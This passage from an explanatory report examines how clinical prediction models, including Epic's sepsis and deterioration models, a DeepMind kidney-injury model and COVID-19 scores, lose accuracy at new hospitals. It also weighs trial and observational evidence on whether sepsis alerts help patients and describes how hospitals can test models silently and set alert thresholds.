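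The model may have been useful anyway. An alert interrupted the nurse and prompted the team to meet at once about the child. After the model was introduced, the average time to a first dose of fluids fell by 17 minutes. The time to antibiotics fell from 112 minutes to 102, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6.1% to 4.7% of sepsis cases, though that could easily be due to chance. A comparison of earlier and later patients also can't rule out that care was improving for other reasons.

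### How much accuracy models usually lose

Cardiovascular medicine has the longest record of external validation. Of 1,382 published cardiovascular risk models in one registry, 807 (58%) had never been externally validated. The other 575 had 2,030 external validations in total, with a median AUROC of 0.73.

The median loss was 11% of the model's advantage over chance. In a quarter of the tests, the loss was about a third or more, enough to lower a model's score from 0.80 to 0.70. In another quarter, there was almost no loss or a small gain.

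By this measure, Epic's readmission model is typical, and its deterioration model did better than most. The end-of-life model is close to the worst quarter, and the sepsis and missed-appointments models are well inside it. The comparison is rough because the Epic figures are averages over several tests and the cardiovascular models were mostly academic work, not products.

Models lose much less of their performance when researchers build them carefully. Reviewers judged 95% of 556 cardiovascular models to be at high risk of bias, for reasons such as small samples or poor handling of missing data. Those models lost a median of 12% of their advantage over chance, while the few at low risk of bias lost about 1%. Much of the usual loss is therefore avoidable, or at least predictable from how developers built the model.

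Cancer models show similar losses in performance. *Prognostic Models for Predicting Overall Survival in Patients with Primary Gastric Cancer* reviews 101 models that predict how long people with stomach cancer will live. The median drop in the c-statistic, which for survival models is similar to the AUROC, was 0.029. Individual results ranged from a gain of 0.044 to a loss of 0.290.

### A kidney-injury model built on veterans

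In 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI company, published a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors usually detect the injury from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. DeepMind used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and reported an AUROC of 0.92. But 94% of the patients were men, and DeepMind didn't release the model, so nobody outside the company could test it directly.

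Cao (2024), in *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models*, describes how a University of Michigan team rebuilt one version of DeepMind's model. The team chose the gradient-boosted tree version, which had an AUROC of 0.89, because the VA's computers could not efficiently train the neural network, which had an AUROC of 0.92. The team trained its copy on veterans from 118 VA hospitals, then tested it on other veterans and on 99,248 hospitalizations at Michigan, where half of the patients were women. The model made a new prediction every six hours.

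Finally, the team adapted the model to Michigan by keeping its 160 rounds of trees and adding ten more, fitted to Michigan patients excluded from the test.

| AUROC for kidney injury in the next 48 hours | Veterans | Michigan | Michigan, after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any stage | 0.820 | 0.847 | 0.852 |
| Stage 2 or worse (creatinine at least doubled) | 0.774 | 0.655 | 0.818 |
| Stage 3 or worse | 0.834 | 0.798 | 0.872 |
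| Needing dialysis | 0.950 | 0.956 | 0.935 |

For injuries of stage 2 or worse, which matter more to patients, the model lost over 40% of its advantage over chance at Michigan compared with the VA. It also overestimated the risk of every stage. A hospital that looked only at the first row would conclude that the model worked slightly better at Michigan.

The update fixed most of this with a modest amount of local data, though it made the model slightly worse at ranking patients by their risk of needing dialysis. It also made the model less suitable for the hospitals where it was developed. Among women at the VA, the AUROC for stage 3 or worse fell from 0.711 to 0.691. For men, it was 0.828 after the update.

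The team had expected the lack of women in the training data to explain the model's weakness with women. In the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, Cao says this explanation wasn't enough, because the gap remained at the VA after the model had learned from thousands of women at Michigan. The researchers also still found differences when they compared women with similar characteristics at the two health systems. They suspect that VA doctors treat or test men and women differently, but they didn't check this. The article's statement that the model did worse for women at both places is too broad, because at Michigan it predicted kidney injury of any stage about equally well for women (0.848) and men (0.844).

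The experiment doesn't show how DeepMind's own model would perform elsewhere. The copy had 1,467 inputs, compared with the original's 3,599, and was less accurate even on veterans (0.82 compared with 0.89). Its accuracy also ranged from 0.615 at one VA hospital to 0.985 at another, although some of that spread is probably due to small numbers of patients.

Other kidney-injury models have given mixed results when moved to new hospitals. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, tested one across six American health systems and concluded that it would probably lose accuracy when moved, because the risk factors differed between populations. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2020), in *Internal and External Validation of a Machine Learning Risk Score*, used about 500,000 admissions to six hospitals and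 reported similarly high AUROCs inside and outside the centre where they had built their model.

### COVID-19 models and a single oxygen reading

*Predicting In-Hospital Mortality in Severe COVID-19* reviews 71 studies that developed models during the first wave in 2020 to predict COVID-19 patients' risk of death. All reported very good to outstanding performance on their own patients.

*Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults* (Gupta, Marks and colleagues, 2020) tested the models on patients whose data had not been used to build them. Seventeen were new models for COVID-19, and five were older scores for other purposes. The patients were 411 adults admitted to University College Hospital in London between February and April 2020. Of these, 180 deteriorated (died or needed breathing support beyond ordinary oxygen), including 115 who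 died.

The AUROCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.78. One of the two best results came from NEWS2, a general score that British hospitals were already using before the pandemic. In the same study, a patient's oxygen saturation on arrival alone predicted deterioration with an AUROC of 0.76, and age alone predicted death equally well.

With only 411 patients, the difference between 0.76 and 0.78 means little. The researchers therefore also compared net benefit, which takes false alarms into account. No model did consistently better than the oxygen reading or the patient's age across the range of thresholds they tested.

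The predicted risks were often badly wrong as well. One Chinese model overestimated the odds of deterioration about 70-fold on average. Much of the error came from a difference in how deterioration was defined. The model's developers had counted patients as severe if their oxygen saturation was 93% or lower. More than half of the London patients were below that level when they arrived, so Gupta and colleagues had to use their own definition, which fewer patients met.

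Missing data made some results uncertain. One model, which predicts death from three blood tests, had an AUROC of 0.58, but doctors had ordered one of those tests for fewer than half of the patients, so the team filled in the missing values with statistical estimates. The study also covered only one hospital, and some of the models may have done better elsewhere.

### Predicting who will respond to schizophrenia treatment

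The kidney and COVID-19 models predict how an illness will develop. Psychiatrists also want to predict which patients a drug will help. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) used data from five clinical trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. The trials were unusually alike. They all compared a drug with a placebo, measured symptoms on the same scale and recorded results after four weeks.

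The team had outcomes for 1,513 patients. For each trial, they built a model to predict whether a patient would be in remission at four weeks, using up to 217 inputs, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Random guessing scores 0.50 on average.

| Patients used to test the model | Average balanced accuracy | Models or pairs above chance |
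|---|---|---|
| The same patients used to build it | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from another trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from the fifth trial, after building on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

The drop from 0.72 to 0.60, two-thirds of the total, is due to overfitting, which an ordinary internal validation would have revealed. The rest appeared only when the researchers tested a model on patients from another trial. This second drop is smaller, but it removed more than half of the little accuracy above chance that remained.

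Combining data from four trials didn't help, so more varied training data may not solve the problem. Chekroud and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The patients may have differed too much between trials, which included teenagers, older adults and people in their first episode of illness. The trials may not have recorded what matters most, such as family stress or homelessness. Or the outcome may depend on details of each trial, such as how it recruited patients. A model can't learn the effect of those details from a single trial because they are the same for everyone in it.

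Later work suggests that the number of inputs was also a problem, since uninformative inputs make overfitting easier. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* reports that models built on only 384 patients worked on new patients with 33 informative inputs. When the researchers added many uninformative inputs, the models failed even with 1,414 patients.

In another study, models did carry over between two groups, 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 in a first episode of psychosis. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* reports a balanced accuracy for remission of 62% to 69% within each group and 64% to 66% when the researchers applied each model to the other group. The title of the 2024 paper is therefore too sweeping if it is taken to cover all such models. Still, the accuracy was modest in both groups, and a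 psychiatrist who relied on it would often be wrong about individual patients.

### A sepsis model that worked at other hospitals

Duke Health, in North Carolina, developed its own sepsis model, Sepsis Watch. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on 205,005 emergency department encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four sites of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

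This is strong evidence that a sepsis model can rank patients well far from where it was developed and in a different kind of hospital. But the AUROC is higher partly because many patients are plainly not septic, as with any AUROC from an emergency department. The precision-recall area, roughly the average PPV over all levels of sensitivity, was only 0.18 to 0.25, so most alerts would still be false at many of the thresholds a hospital might choose.

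The model's error rate was more than twice as high at the worst site as at the best, although Valan and colleagues describe the variation between sites as small. It ranked more than 9 of every 100 pairs of patients in the wrong order at the worst site, compared with 4 at the best. Duke researchers also took part in the study, so a test by a team with no connection to the model would be more convincing.

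### Which results reach publication

Hospitals can compare a model's claims only with published tests. Patel and colleagues warn that disappointing results may be less likely to appear in journals, which would make their pooled AUROCs too high. They may have added to this bias by excluding conference abstracts and papers that gave no AUROC. The AUROC requirement would have excluded the study of two Houston emergency departments, where version 1 of the sepsis model caught few cases in time.

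Selection can also make the models look worse than they are. Researchers may be more inclined to test a product their colleagues already distrust, and a widely used model's failure is more newsworthy than evidence that it works as advertised. Patel and colleagues excluded preprints, and their pooled sepsis figure doesn't include the better result from UCHealth in Colorado. Nobody knows whether the selection effects that favor Epic's models are larger than those that count against them.

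For cardiovascular models, the effect can be estimated by comparing two sets of tests. The median loss of 11% comes from tests that researchers chose to run and managed to publish. In the study of 104 cardiovascular models that Van Calster and colleagues cite, researchers tested the whole set on data they already had. Those models lost nearly half of their advantage over chance, or about 30% after adjustment for the narrower range of patients in the new data. The two sets of models differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that published tests considerably understate how much accuracy a typical model loses.

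One reason may be that developers often test their own models. Of the 32 external validations of stomach cancer models, 22 appeared in the same paper that introduced the model. Developers who get a poor result on outside patients can revise the model or leave the test out without readers knowing.

The highest reported score also tends to be an overestimate, even when every developer is honest. Suppose ten teams build equally good models, each with a true AUROC of 0.70, and test them on small samples, so that chance typically shifts each result by about 0.05. The best of the ten results will be about 0.78 on average, but a hospital that picks that model for its score should expect 0.70 on its own patients. This drop grows with the number of models to choose from, which may help explain why so many COVID-19 models looked excellent at first.

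Calibration is the largest gap in the evidence. Of the 32 stomach cancer validations, 24 didn't assess it, and neither did about half of the cardiovascular ones. Most of the studies that Patel and colleagues reviewed didn't report it either, so Patel and colleagues couldn't tell whether Epic's models predict risks that are too high or too low.

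## Do sepsis alerts help patients?

Sepsis alerts can get patients treated sooner, but the evidence that they prevent deaths is much weaker. In a randomized trial of version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model at MetroHealth in Cleveland, patients got antibiotics about 40 minutes earlier when staff could see the alerts. The trial was too small to show whether the alerts reduced deaths. Most reports of large drops in deaths come from non-randomized studies, where something other than the alerts may explain the drop.

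### Why accuracy and benefit can differ

An alert helps a patient only if it reaches someone who has not yet acted, that person responds, and earlier treatment makes a difference. The AUROC does not measure any of these conditions. In Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, says that a validation study tests how the model performs, whereas his team asked, "Can a physician do better with the presence of a model?"

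Version 1 ranked patients rather poorly in most tests, yet the median time from arrival to antibiotics at MetroHealth was 2.3 hours with visible alerts and 3.0 hours without. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a randomized trial of a much more accurate model (AUROC 0.93) at a hospital in Thailand, where the median time fell from 50 minutes to 46. The hospital was already so fast that even a perfect model could have saved little time, though the share of patients treated within an hour rose from 60% to 68%.

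Even an early alert may not speed up treatment. *Do Customized Electronic Health Records-Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians Treat Suspected Sepsis* covers 7,084 emergency patients at a hospital with a customized Epic alert. The alert came before the first antibiotic order in 78% of cases, but it did not shorten the time to that order. Doctors may already have been waiting for test results or have ignored the alert.

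Researchers seldom check whether sepsis alerts help patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* covers 11 studies of machine-learning alerts, but only three examined patient outcomes after a hospital started using the model.

### How many false alarms is a true one worth?

Without a trial, a hospital can at least ask whether the true alerts are worth the false ones. Net benefit puts both on one scale:

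net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1−t)

TP is the number of flagged patients with sepsis, FP is the number flagged without it, and n is the number of all patients. t is the lowest risk of sepsis at which staff would think it worth acting, whatever the model's score. If t is 10%, each false alarm subtracts a ninth (0.1/0.9) of what a true alert adds.

In the 2021 Michigan study of 38,455 hospitalizations, the model flagged 843 with sepsis and 6,128 without it. The table compares the alert with checking every patient once. With no alert and no checks, the score would be zero.

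| Risk at which staff would act | False alarms accepted per true one | Net benefit of the alert, per 1,000 | Net benefit of checking everyone, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| 10% | 9 | 4.2 | −37.4 |
| 20% | 4 | −17.9 | −167.0 |

The alert raised 6,128 false alarms and 843 true ones, or about seven false alarms for each true one. Staff who would accept fewer than that would be better off without it. Checking everyone would find the 1,709 cases the model missed, but would add 29,775 needless checks, or about 17 for each extra case. Staff who would accept more than 17 would therefore do better to check everyone. The alert is better than both alternatives only for staff who would accept between seven and 17 needless checks for each case found. That range is plausible for a quick look at a patient but not for a course of antibiotics.

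This calculation favors the model because it counts alerts as useful even when doctors were already treating the patient. If only the 183 alerts for patients without timely antibiotics count as useful, the break-even point rises from seven to about 37. Andrew Wong, who led the Michigan study, similarly said in Relias Media's *Two Similar Studies, Two Different Conclusions* that the model had "minimal benefit above usual clinical practice".

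Anyone who calculates net benefit also assumes that finding a case helps the patient. To test this, researchers have to compare similar patients with and without the alert.

### The randomized trial of version 1

*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports such a comparison from MetroHealth's main emergency department between August and December 2019. The last digit of each patient's internal ID determined their group. In one group, an alert put a flag on the staff's patient-tracking board and notified a pharmacist. In the other, the software recorded the alert without showing it.

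| | Alert shown (285 patients) | Alert hidden (313 patients) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours | 0.039 |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 0.011 |
| Deaths in hospital | 13 (4.6%) | 25 (8.0%) | 0.086 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 17 (6.0%) | 31 (9.9%) | 0.077 |

The figures for deaths come from Tarabichi (2021), *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*, a talk to Ohio hospitals. The death rate was lower with the alerts, but a difference this large would arise by chance fairly often in a trial of this size. The trial would have needed roughly 800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 8.0% to 4.6%.

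The evidence for faster treatment is stronger, and it is the best evidence in favour of version 1, but it's less clear how much of the improvement came from the prediction. The time between ordering an antibiotic and giving it fell from 0.7 hours to 0.4. A doctor had already decided to treat when the antibiotic was ordered, so the improvement probably came from the pharmacist. A cruder alarm that called the same pharmacist might have worked as well, but the trial had no third group to test that.

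Tarabichi attributes the contrast with Michigan partly to MetroHealth's using the model only in the emergency department. The hospital had also run it silently for nine months beforehand and found that the alert came before antibiotics in 54% of cases, so alerts could often have led to earlier treatment. The same doctors treated both groups, so if the visible alerts made them more watchful in general, the measured effect may be too small. But the trial covered one department over five months, and nobody has repeated it elsewhere.

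### Larger randomized trials

Three bigger trials tested other kinds of alert. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* randomized patients with suspected sepsis whose treatment was running late, and paged the clinicians treating about half of them. A trial of about 60,000 admissions on 74 hospital units, described by NEJM Journal Watch, tested a machine-learning model that uses nurses' documentation to warn of any kind of deterioration.

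The third, SCREEN, took place in five Saudi hospitals between 2019 and 2021 and used no machine learning. According to Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, the alert appeared when a patient had two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

| Trial | Patients or admissions | Deaths with alerts | Deaths without |
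|---|---|---|---|
| MetroHealth | 598 | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| Pages about late treatment | 1,377 | 8.4% | 8.3% |
| SCREEN | 60,055 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Nurses' documentation | about 60,000 | 0.55% | 0.95% |

The pages improved care but had no visible effect on deaths. With the pages, 22.7% of patients received all the recommended treatments, compared with 17.1% in the control group. This difference was so small that a trial of 1,377 patients was very unlikely to detect a change in mortality.

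SCREEN is harder to interpret because it reported a 15% lower risk of death, yet the raw death rates were practically the same. The difference comes from its stepped-wedge design, in which every ward began with silent alerts and groups of wards switched to visible ones in random order until all had them. Patients with visible alerts therefore tended to be in hospital later, and 11.8% of them had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. Later patients were probably sicker, so the alerts could well have prevented deaths even though the raw rates were similar. But the estimated benefit, about one death prevented for every 206 patients screened, depends on a statistical model of how many patients would have died without visible alerts in those later months, during the pandemic.

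The clearest evidence on deaths comes from the trial on 74 units, which found one fewer death for every 250 patients. Nurses tend to write more about a patient who worries them, so the model may have helped by making doctors aware of that worry. The trial isn't evidence that the Epic Sepsis Model helps patients, because that model uses different data and predicts a different outcome.

### Before-and-after studies

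Most other evidence comes from comparing patients before and after a hospital switched on an alert, but hospitals change in other ways at the same time. In one health system, emergency patients got antibiotics 2.87 hours sooner after a site adopted an alert based on Epic's model, along with extra support for sepsis care. But researchers found no difference when they compared that site over the same period with others in the system that used an older alert based on signs of inflammation.

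Another problem, according to Tarabichi, is that recorded sepsis mortality nearly always falls over time, perhaps because doctors diagnose more mild cases. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, a 2022 meta-analysis, concludes that automated alerts reduce deaths, but that conclusion depends on the quality of the comparisons it pooled, and pooling studies doesn't remove a bias they share.

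The evaluation of COMPOSER, a neural network developed at the University of California San Diego, is a good test of how far such a study can be trusted. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied 6,217 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments, 5,065 of them before nurses began to see the alerts and 1,152 in the five months after. Of the later patients, 9.5% died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% the researchers had predicted from past trends, a difference they estimated at 22 lives.

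Before the alerts, however, the death rate was 10.3%. More than half of the reported reduction of 1.9 percentage points therefore comes from the prediction that the death rate would have risen without the alerts. The prediction may be right, since the alerts ran from December to April and infections are worse in winter, but no one observed the predicted rise.

The number of patients with sepsis also rose, from 7.2 a day to 7.9. If the alerts led doctors to take cultures and give antibiotics to people who would have recovered anyway, those people would count as sepsis cases under Sepsis-3 and lower the death rate even if the alerts saved no one. By a rough calculation, the two hospitals had about three sepsis deaths every four days both before and after. However, patients were about equally ill at the onset of sepsis in both periods, which counts against this explanation.

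It is also unclear what saved the 22. The share of patients who got antibiotics on time was 84.6%, compared with a predicted 82.8%, a difference of about 21 people if it applied to all 1,152. Antibiotics alone could account for the lives saved only if nearly all of those 21 would otherwise have died, or if many other patients also got them sooner within the permitted time. More patients also received enough fluids. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, and Boussina and colleagues say that the study's design cannot establish cause.

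The largest recent study concerns the Epic Deterioration Index (EDI). *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes how 11 hospitals in New Jersey now send a notification straight to the phones of the rapid response team when a patient scores above 60. These teams bring intensive-care staff to the bedside. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that among 23,132 high-risk patients, the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, while the share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%.

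Those death rates amount to a 24% fall in the odds of dying. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced this to 18%, so part of the improvement came from a change in who the patients were, and they may also have differed in ways that weren't recorded. The hospitals had also trained staff and changed their procedures. The study's senior author said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". If so, a hospital that buys only the algorithm can't expect the same result.

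Two other studies of deterioration alerts also suggest a benefit. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found a 16% lower risk of death within 30 days of an alert when rapid response teams could act on it, though again without randomization. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used a stronger method on 9,938 patients at one hospital, comparing those who scored just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups are about equally ill, but only the first sets off the alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert. The combined rate of transfers to intensive care, cardiac arrests and rapid response calls fell by 10.4 percentage points.

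In that study, fewer rapid response calls counted as a success. In New Jersey the calls rose by half, and the hospitals said this was how the alert saved lives. Either a fall or a rise in calls can be a good sign, which is a reason to give more weight to deaths than to counts of staff actions.

### When doctors answer an alert promptly

The best-known claim that a sepsis model saves lives rests on a comparison between two groups of patients, both flagged by the model. TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), developed at Johns Hopkins University, monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Its developers studied the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they had antibiotics. Clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of them and did not for the other 2,657. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among the patients whose alerts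 were promptly confirmed.

Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so it can't show what would have happened without TREWS. The two groups also differ because a doctor who already suspects sepsis will readily confirm an alert, and would treat the patient quickly even without it.

Suppose an alert has no effect and flags 1,000 patients with sepsis. Doctors already suspect sepsis in 500 of them and treat them early, and 10% of this group die. Doctors recognize sepsis late in the other 500, and 16% of them die. Doctors promptly confirm 80% of the alerts in the first group and 30% in the second.

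| | Confirmed promptly | Not confirmed promptly |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis already suspected | 400 (40 deaths) | 100 (10 deaths) |
| Sepsis not yet suspected | 150 (24 deaths) | 350 (56 deaths) |
| Mortality | 64 of 550 = 11.6% | 66 of 450 = 14.7% |

A useless alert thus appears to lower mortality by three points, about as much as TREWS did.

*Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls* (Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect with real records from more than 660,000 emergency visits. The researchers assigned patients imaginary alerts at random times, then split them into a "prompt" group and a comparison group, mainly by whether a raised lactate result was already available. Although no patient had received a real alert, mortality was lower in the "prompt" group at both health systems: 3.3% versus 6.4% at one and 3.6% versus 5.1% at the other. The gap disappeared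 when the researchers adjusted for whether a lactate result existed.

Adams, Henry and Saria (2022) replied in *Addressing the 'coin flip model' and the role of 'process of care'* that no doctor would respond to random alerts in this way. They also said the simulation assumed a far stronger link between early tests and prompt confirmation than the TREWS data showed. The data did show some link, since doctors had ordered cultures before the alert for 70% of the patients with prompt confirmation and 51% of the others. When the developers adjusted for earlier orders and for how busy the ward was, the difference in mortality shrank from 3.3 percentage points to 2.7 (confidence interval 1.1 to 4.5).

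The reply shows that the critics' example exaggerated the bias, but not that TREWS caused the remaining 2.7-point difference, because a doctor's orders only partly reflect what the doctor suspects. Both sides also had commercial ties. Nemati and Shashikumar co-founded the company Healcisio, and Saria is affiliated with Bayesian Health, which markets TREWS. Nemati's group called for randomized trials, but its own COMPOSER study, published two years later, was not randomized.

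Later accounts leave out the caveats. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes the TREWS work as a trial that "showed reduced sepsis mortality". The US Food and Drug Administration has since cleared the system, according to HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026), but none of the studies described here is a randomized trial of its effect on deaths.

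### Unneeded antibiotics, ignored alerts and neglected patients

An alert that prompts doctors to treat sepsis sooner may also prompt them to treat people who don't have it. In SCREEN, 80.8% of patients who set off a visible alert started new antibiotics during their stay on the ward, compared with 72.2% of those who set off a silent one. Infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often takes hold after antibiotics, were more common with visible alerts (0.6% of all patients compared with 0.5%, and 30% higher odds after adjustment). New dialysis and emergency calls for cardiac arrest were also more common, but fewer patients acquired drug-resistant bacteria.

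These findings of harm depend on the same kind of statistical adjustment as the 15% reduction in mortality, so anyone who accepts that reduction should also take the harms seriously.

MetroHealth found no increase in antibiotic use or in *C. difficile*. The antibiotic result is mildly reassuring, but the *C. difficile* result is weak evidence, since at SCREEN's rates a group of 300 patients would have only one or two cases. Boussina and colleagues didn't examine how COMPOSER's alerts affected patients without sepsis, who have nothing to gain from sepsis treatment.

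Staff also learn to ignore an alert that is often wrong. At one large health system, they acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. Some may have acted on alerts without acknowledging them, but a hospital can't rely on an alert that staff rarely acknowledge. COMPOSER produced 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse, and nurses closed only about 6% of them without giving a response. Keeping the number of alerts low may matter as much to patient outcomes as a high AUROC.

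Epic's director of nursing said in Healthcare IT News that version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model alerted for 27% fewer patients than SIRS, an older rule based on signs of inflammation. A hospital that replaces SIRS with the model may therefore have fewer alarms than before, but one that uses both will have more.

False alarms also take staff time away from other patients. If staff had spent ten minutes on each of the 6,128 hospitalizations that version 1 wrongly flagged at Michigan, the total would have been about 1,000 hours, or three hours a day. Studies that follow only flagged patients, such as those of TREWS and the New Jersey hospitals, can't detect harm to the patients a nurse or rapid response team would otherwise have been looking after. SCREEN and the trial on 74 units randomized whole wards and counted every patient on them, so they could detect this harm, which is another reason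 to give them more weight.

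## How can a hospital test a model on its own patients?

A hospital can run the model on live data for several months without showing anyone the scores, compare the scores with what happened to the patients, and then choose an alert threshold its staff can cope with. Mass General Brigham did this with version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2024, before deciding whether to use it. Most American hospitals with predictive models say they test them on their own patients, but in a 2024 survey about a third did not check most of their models for accuracy or bias, or monitor them after launch.

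### Fixing the use, the label and the inputs

Before looking at any scores, the hospital has to decide who will receive the alert and what that person will do. If the alert is meant to help an emergency pharmacist speed up antibiotics, the test should cover only emergency visits, and an alert that comes after the patient has received antibiotics is useless. If the alert goes to a rapid response nurse on the wards, the test should cover ward patients and leave out the thousands of people who visited the emergency department and went home.

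The outcome label should match that purpose. A hospital that wants a better SEP-1 record can test against SEP-1. If it wants to find sepsis that its doctors overlook, it would need clinicians to read a random sample of charts, including those of untreated patients, because all the common labels depend on someone having treated or documented the illness.

Staff then match each of the model's inputs to an item in the hospital's own records, a step called mapping. Errors are easy to make and hard to notice. For example, one laboratory may report lactate in mmol/L and another in mg/dL. A normal level of 1 mmol/L is about 9 mg/dL, but a program designed for mmol/L would process that 9 as 9 mmol/L, a level that indicates grave illness.

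The hospital also has to decide how to handle missing values. Where the records gave no method of oxygen delivery, Dutta and colleagues entered room air, presumably because nurses seldom chart it when a patient is breathing without supplemental oxygen. They left other missing values blank, which the model could handle. They also checked their database queries and sepsis labels against 35 randomly chosen patient records. A sample of that size is enough to catch gross errors, but it would miss a mistake that affected 8% of all records about one time in 20.

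### Running the silent trial

A test on stored records can't show whether a model will work on live data. A 2026 editorial, *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, points out that such a retrospective test doesn't establish whether the model's inputs are available at the point of care. For example, a record may date a blood test to when the nurse drew the sample, although the result arrived an hour later. The retrospective test then gives the model the result an hour too early.

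In a silent trial, the software scores patients using only the data that have arrived by then. Nobody changed the model during Mass General Brigham's trial, and Dutta and colleagues found no drift in its weekly accuracy. But a trial that runs from March to August can't show how the model performs in winter, when influenza brings more feverish patients to emergency departments.

Hospitals that already rely on a model may be unable to run a fully silent trial. Ideally, Wong and colleagues would have tested both versions of Epic's model silently, but the four health systems depended on the alerts for patient care. Such a hospital can still run a new model silently while the old one stays live, as long as its staff keep in mind that the old alerts are influencing treatment.

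Once the scores are stored, the hospital can measure accuracy using only those recorded before clinicians acted. Several cut-off times are worth trying, because at Mass General Brigham the AUROC held up for scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order but fell for scores from before the first lactate order.

The trial has to last until there are enough cases. Van Calster and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller group, which for sepsis is the patients who have it. If a model catches 60 of 100 cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 50% to 70%. If it catches 12 of 20, the range is about 40% to 80%.

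Mass General Brigham had thousands of cases, but its two critical access hospitals (a federal category for small, remote hospitals) had only 102 between them under Sepsis-3 and 19 under SEP-1. At that rate, the two together would need nearly two and a half years to collect 100 SEP-1 cases.

An AUROC based on very few sepsis cases can be misleading, as the results for women admitted through obstetrics show. Only one of 1,397 such admissions counted as sepsis under Sepsis-3, and only one under the Adult Sepsis Event. The AUROC was 0.80 (confidence interval 0.78 to 0.81) under Sepsis-3 and 0.04 (0.03 to 0.05) under the Adult Sepsis Event. The narrow intervals make these figures look precise, but Dutta and colleagues calculated them by resampling the patients they had, which can't show how the model would have scored a second case.

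### Choosing a threshold from the workload

It is safer for a hospital to start from the number of patients its staff can check each day than from a target sensitivity, which may require more checks than they can do. The daily figures below are for all nine Mass General Brigham hospitals together and are calculated from the published results under Sepsis-3.

| | Threshold of 9 | Threshold giving 60% sensitivity |
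|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 82% | 60% |
| PPV | 11% | 20% |
| Patients flagged per day | about 250 | about 104 |
| Of these, patients with sepsis | about 29 | about 21 |

With a threshold of 9, staff check an average of 8.7 patients for each case of sepsis they find. Compared with the higher threshold, they check about 146 more patients a day and find about eight more with sepsis, or roughly 19 checks for each additional case. At ten minutes each, the additional checks take about 24 hours of staff time a day. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the staff would otherwise be doing and how many of the eight patients their doctors were already treating.

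In Dutta and colleagues' net-benefit analysis, the model came out ahead only for staff who would accept many false alarms for each true one.

Daily totals can also hide the busiest hours. At all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, alerts were most frequent just after patients arrived, then gradually declined. A hospital should therefore count alerts by unit and by hour. It may also need more than one threshold. At Mass General Brigham, the best-balanced threshold was 9 for all visits but 18 for patients admitted from the emergency department.

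### Checking subgroups and deciding when to stop

A model that works well on average may still fail some groups of patients. The most useful comparison between groups is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags at the chosen threshold and the share of flags that are correct.

Comparing AUROCs is less informative. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients, but sepsis was less common among the Black patients (2.1% compared with 3.3%). Dutta and colleagues found that performance varied between groups with the incidence of sepsis. The areas under the precision-recall curve were almost equal, at 0.24 and 0.23. A hospital can't tell from any of these figures whether a threshold of 9 would catch the same share of cases in both groups.

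Some subgroups may be too small to support any conclusion. Among patients recorded as multiracial or of another race, 36 had sepsis, and the area under the precision-recall curve could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.09 to 0.32. Checking subgroups also can't reveal a bias in the label, such as the one in the algorithm that used cost as a proxy for illness.

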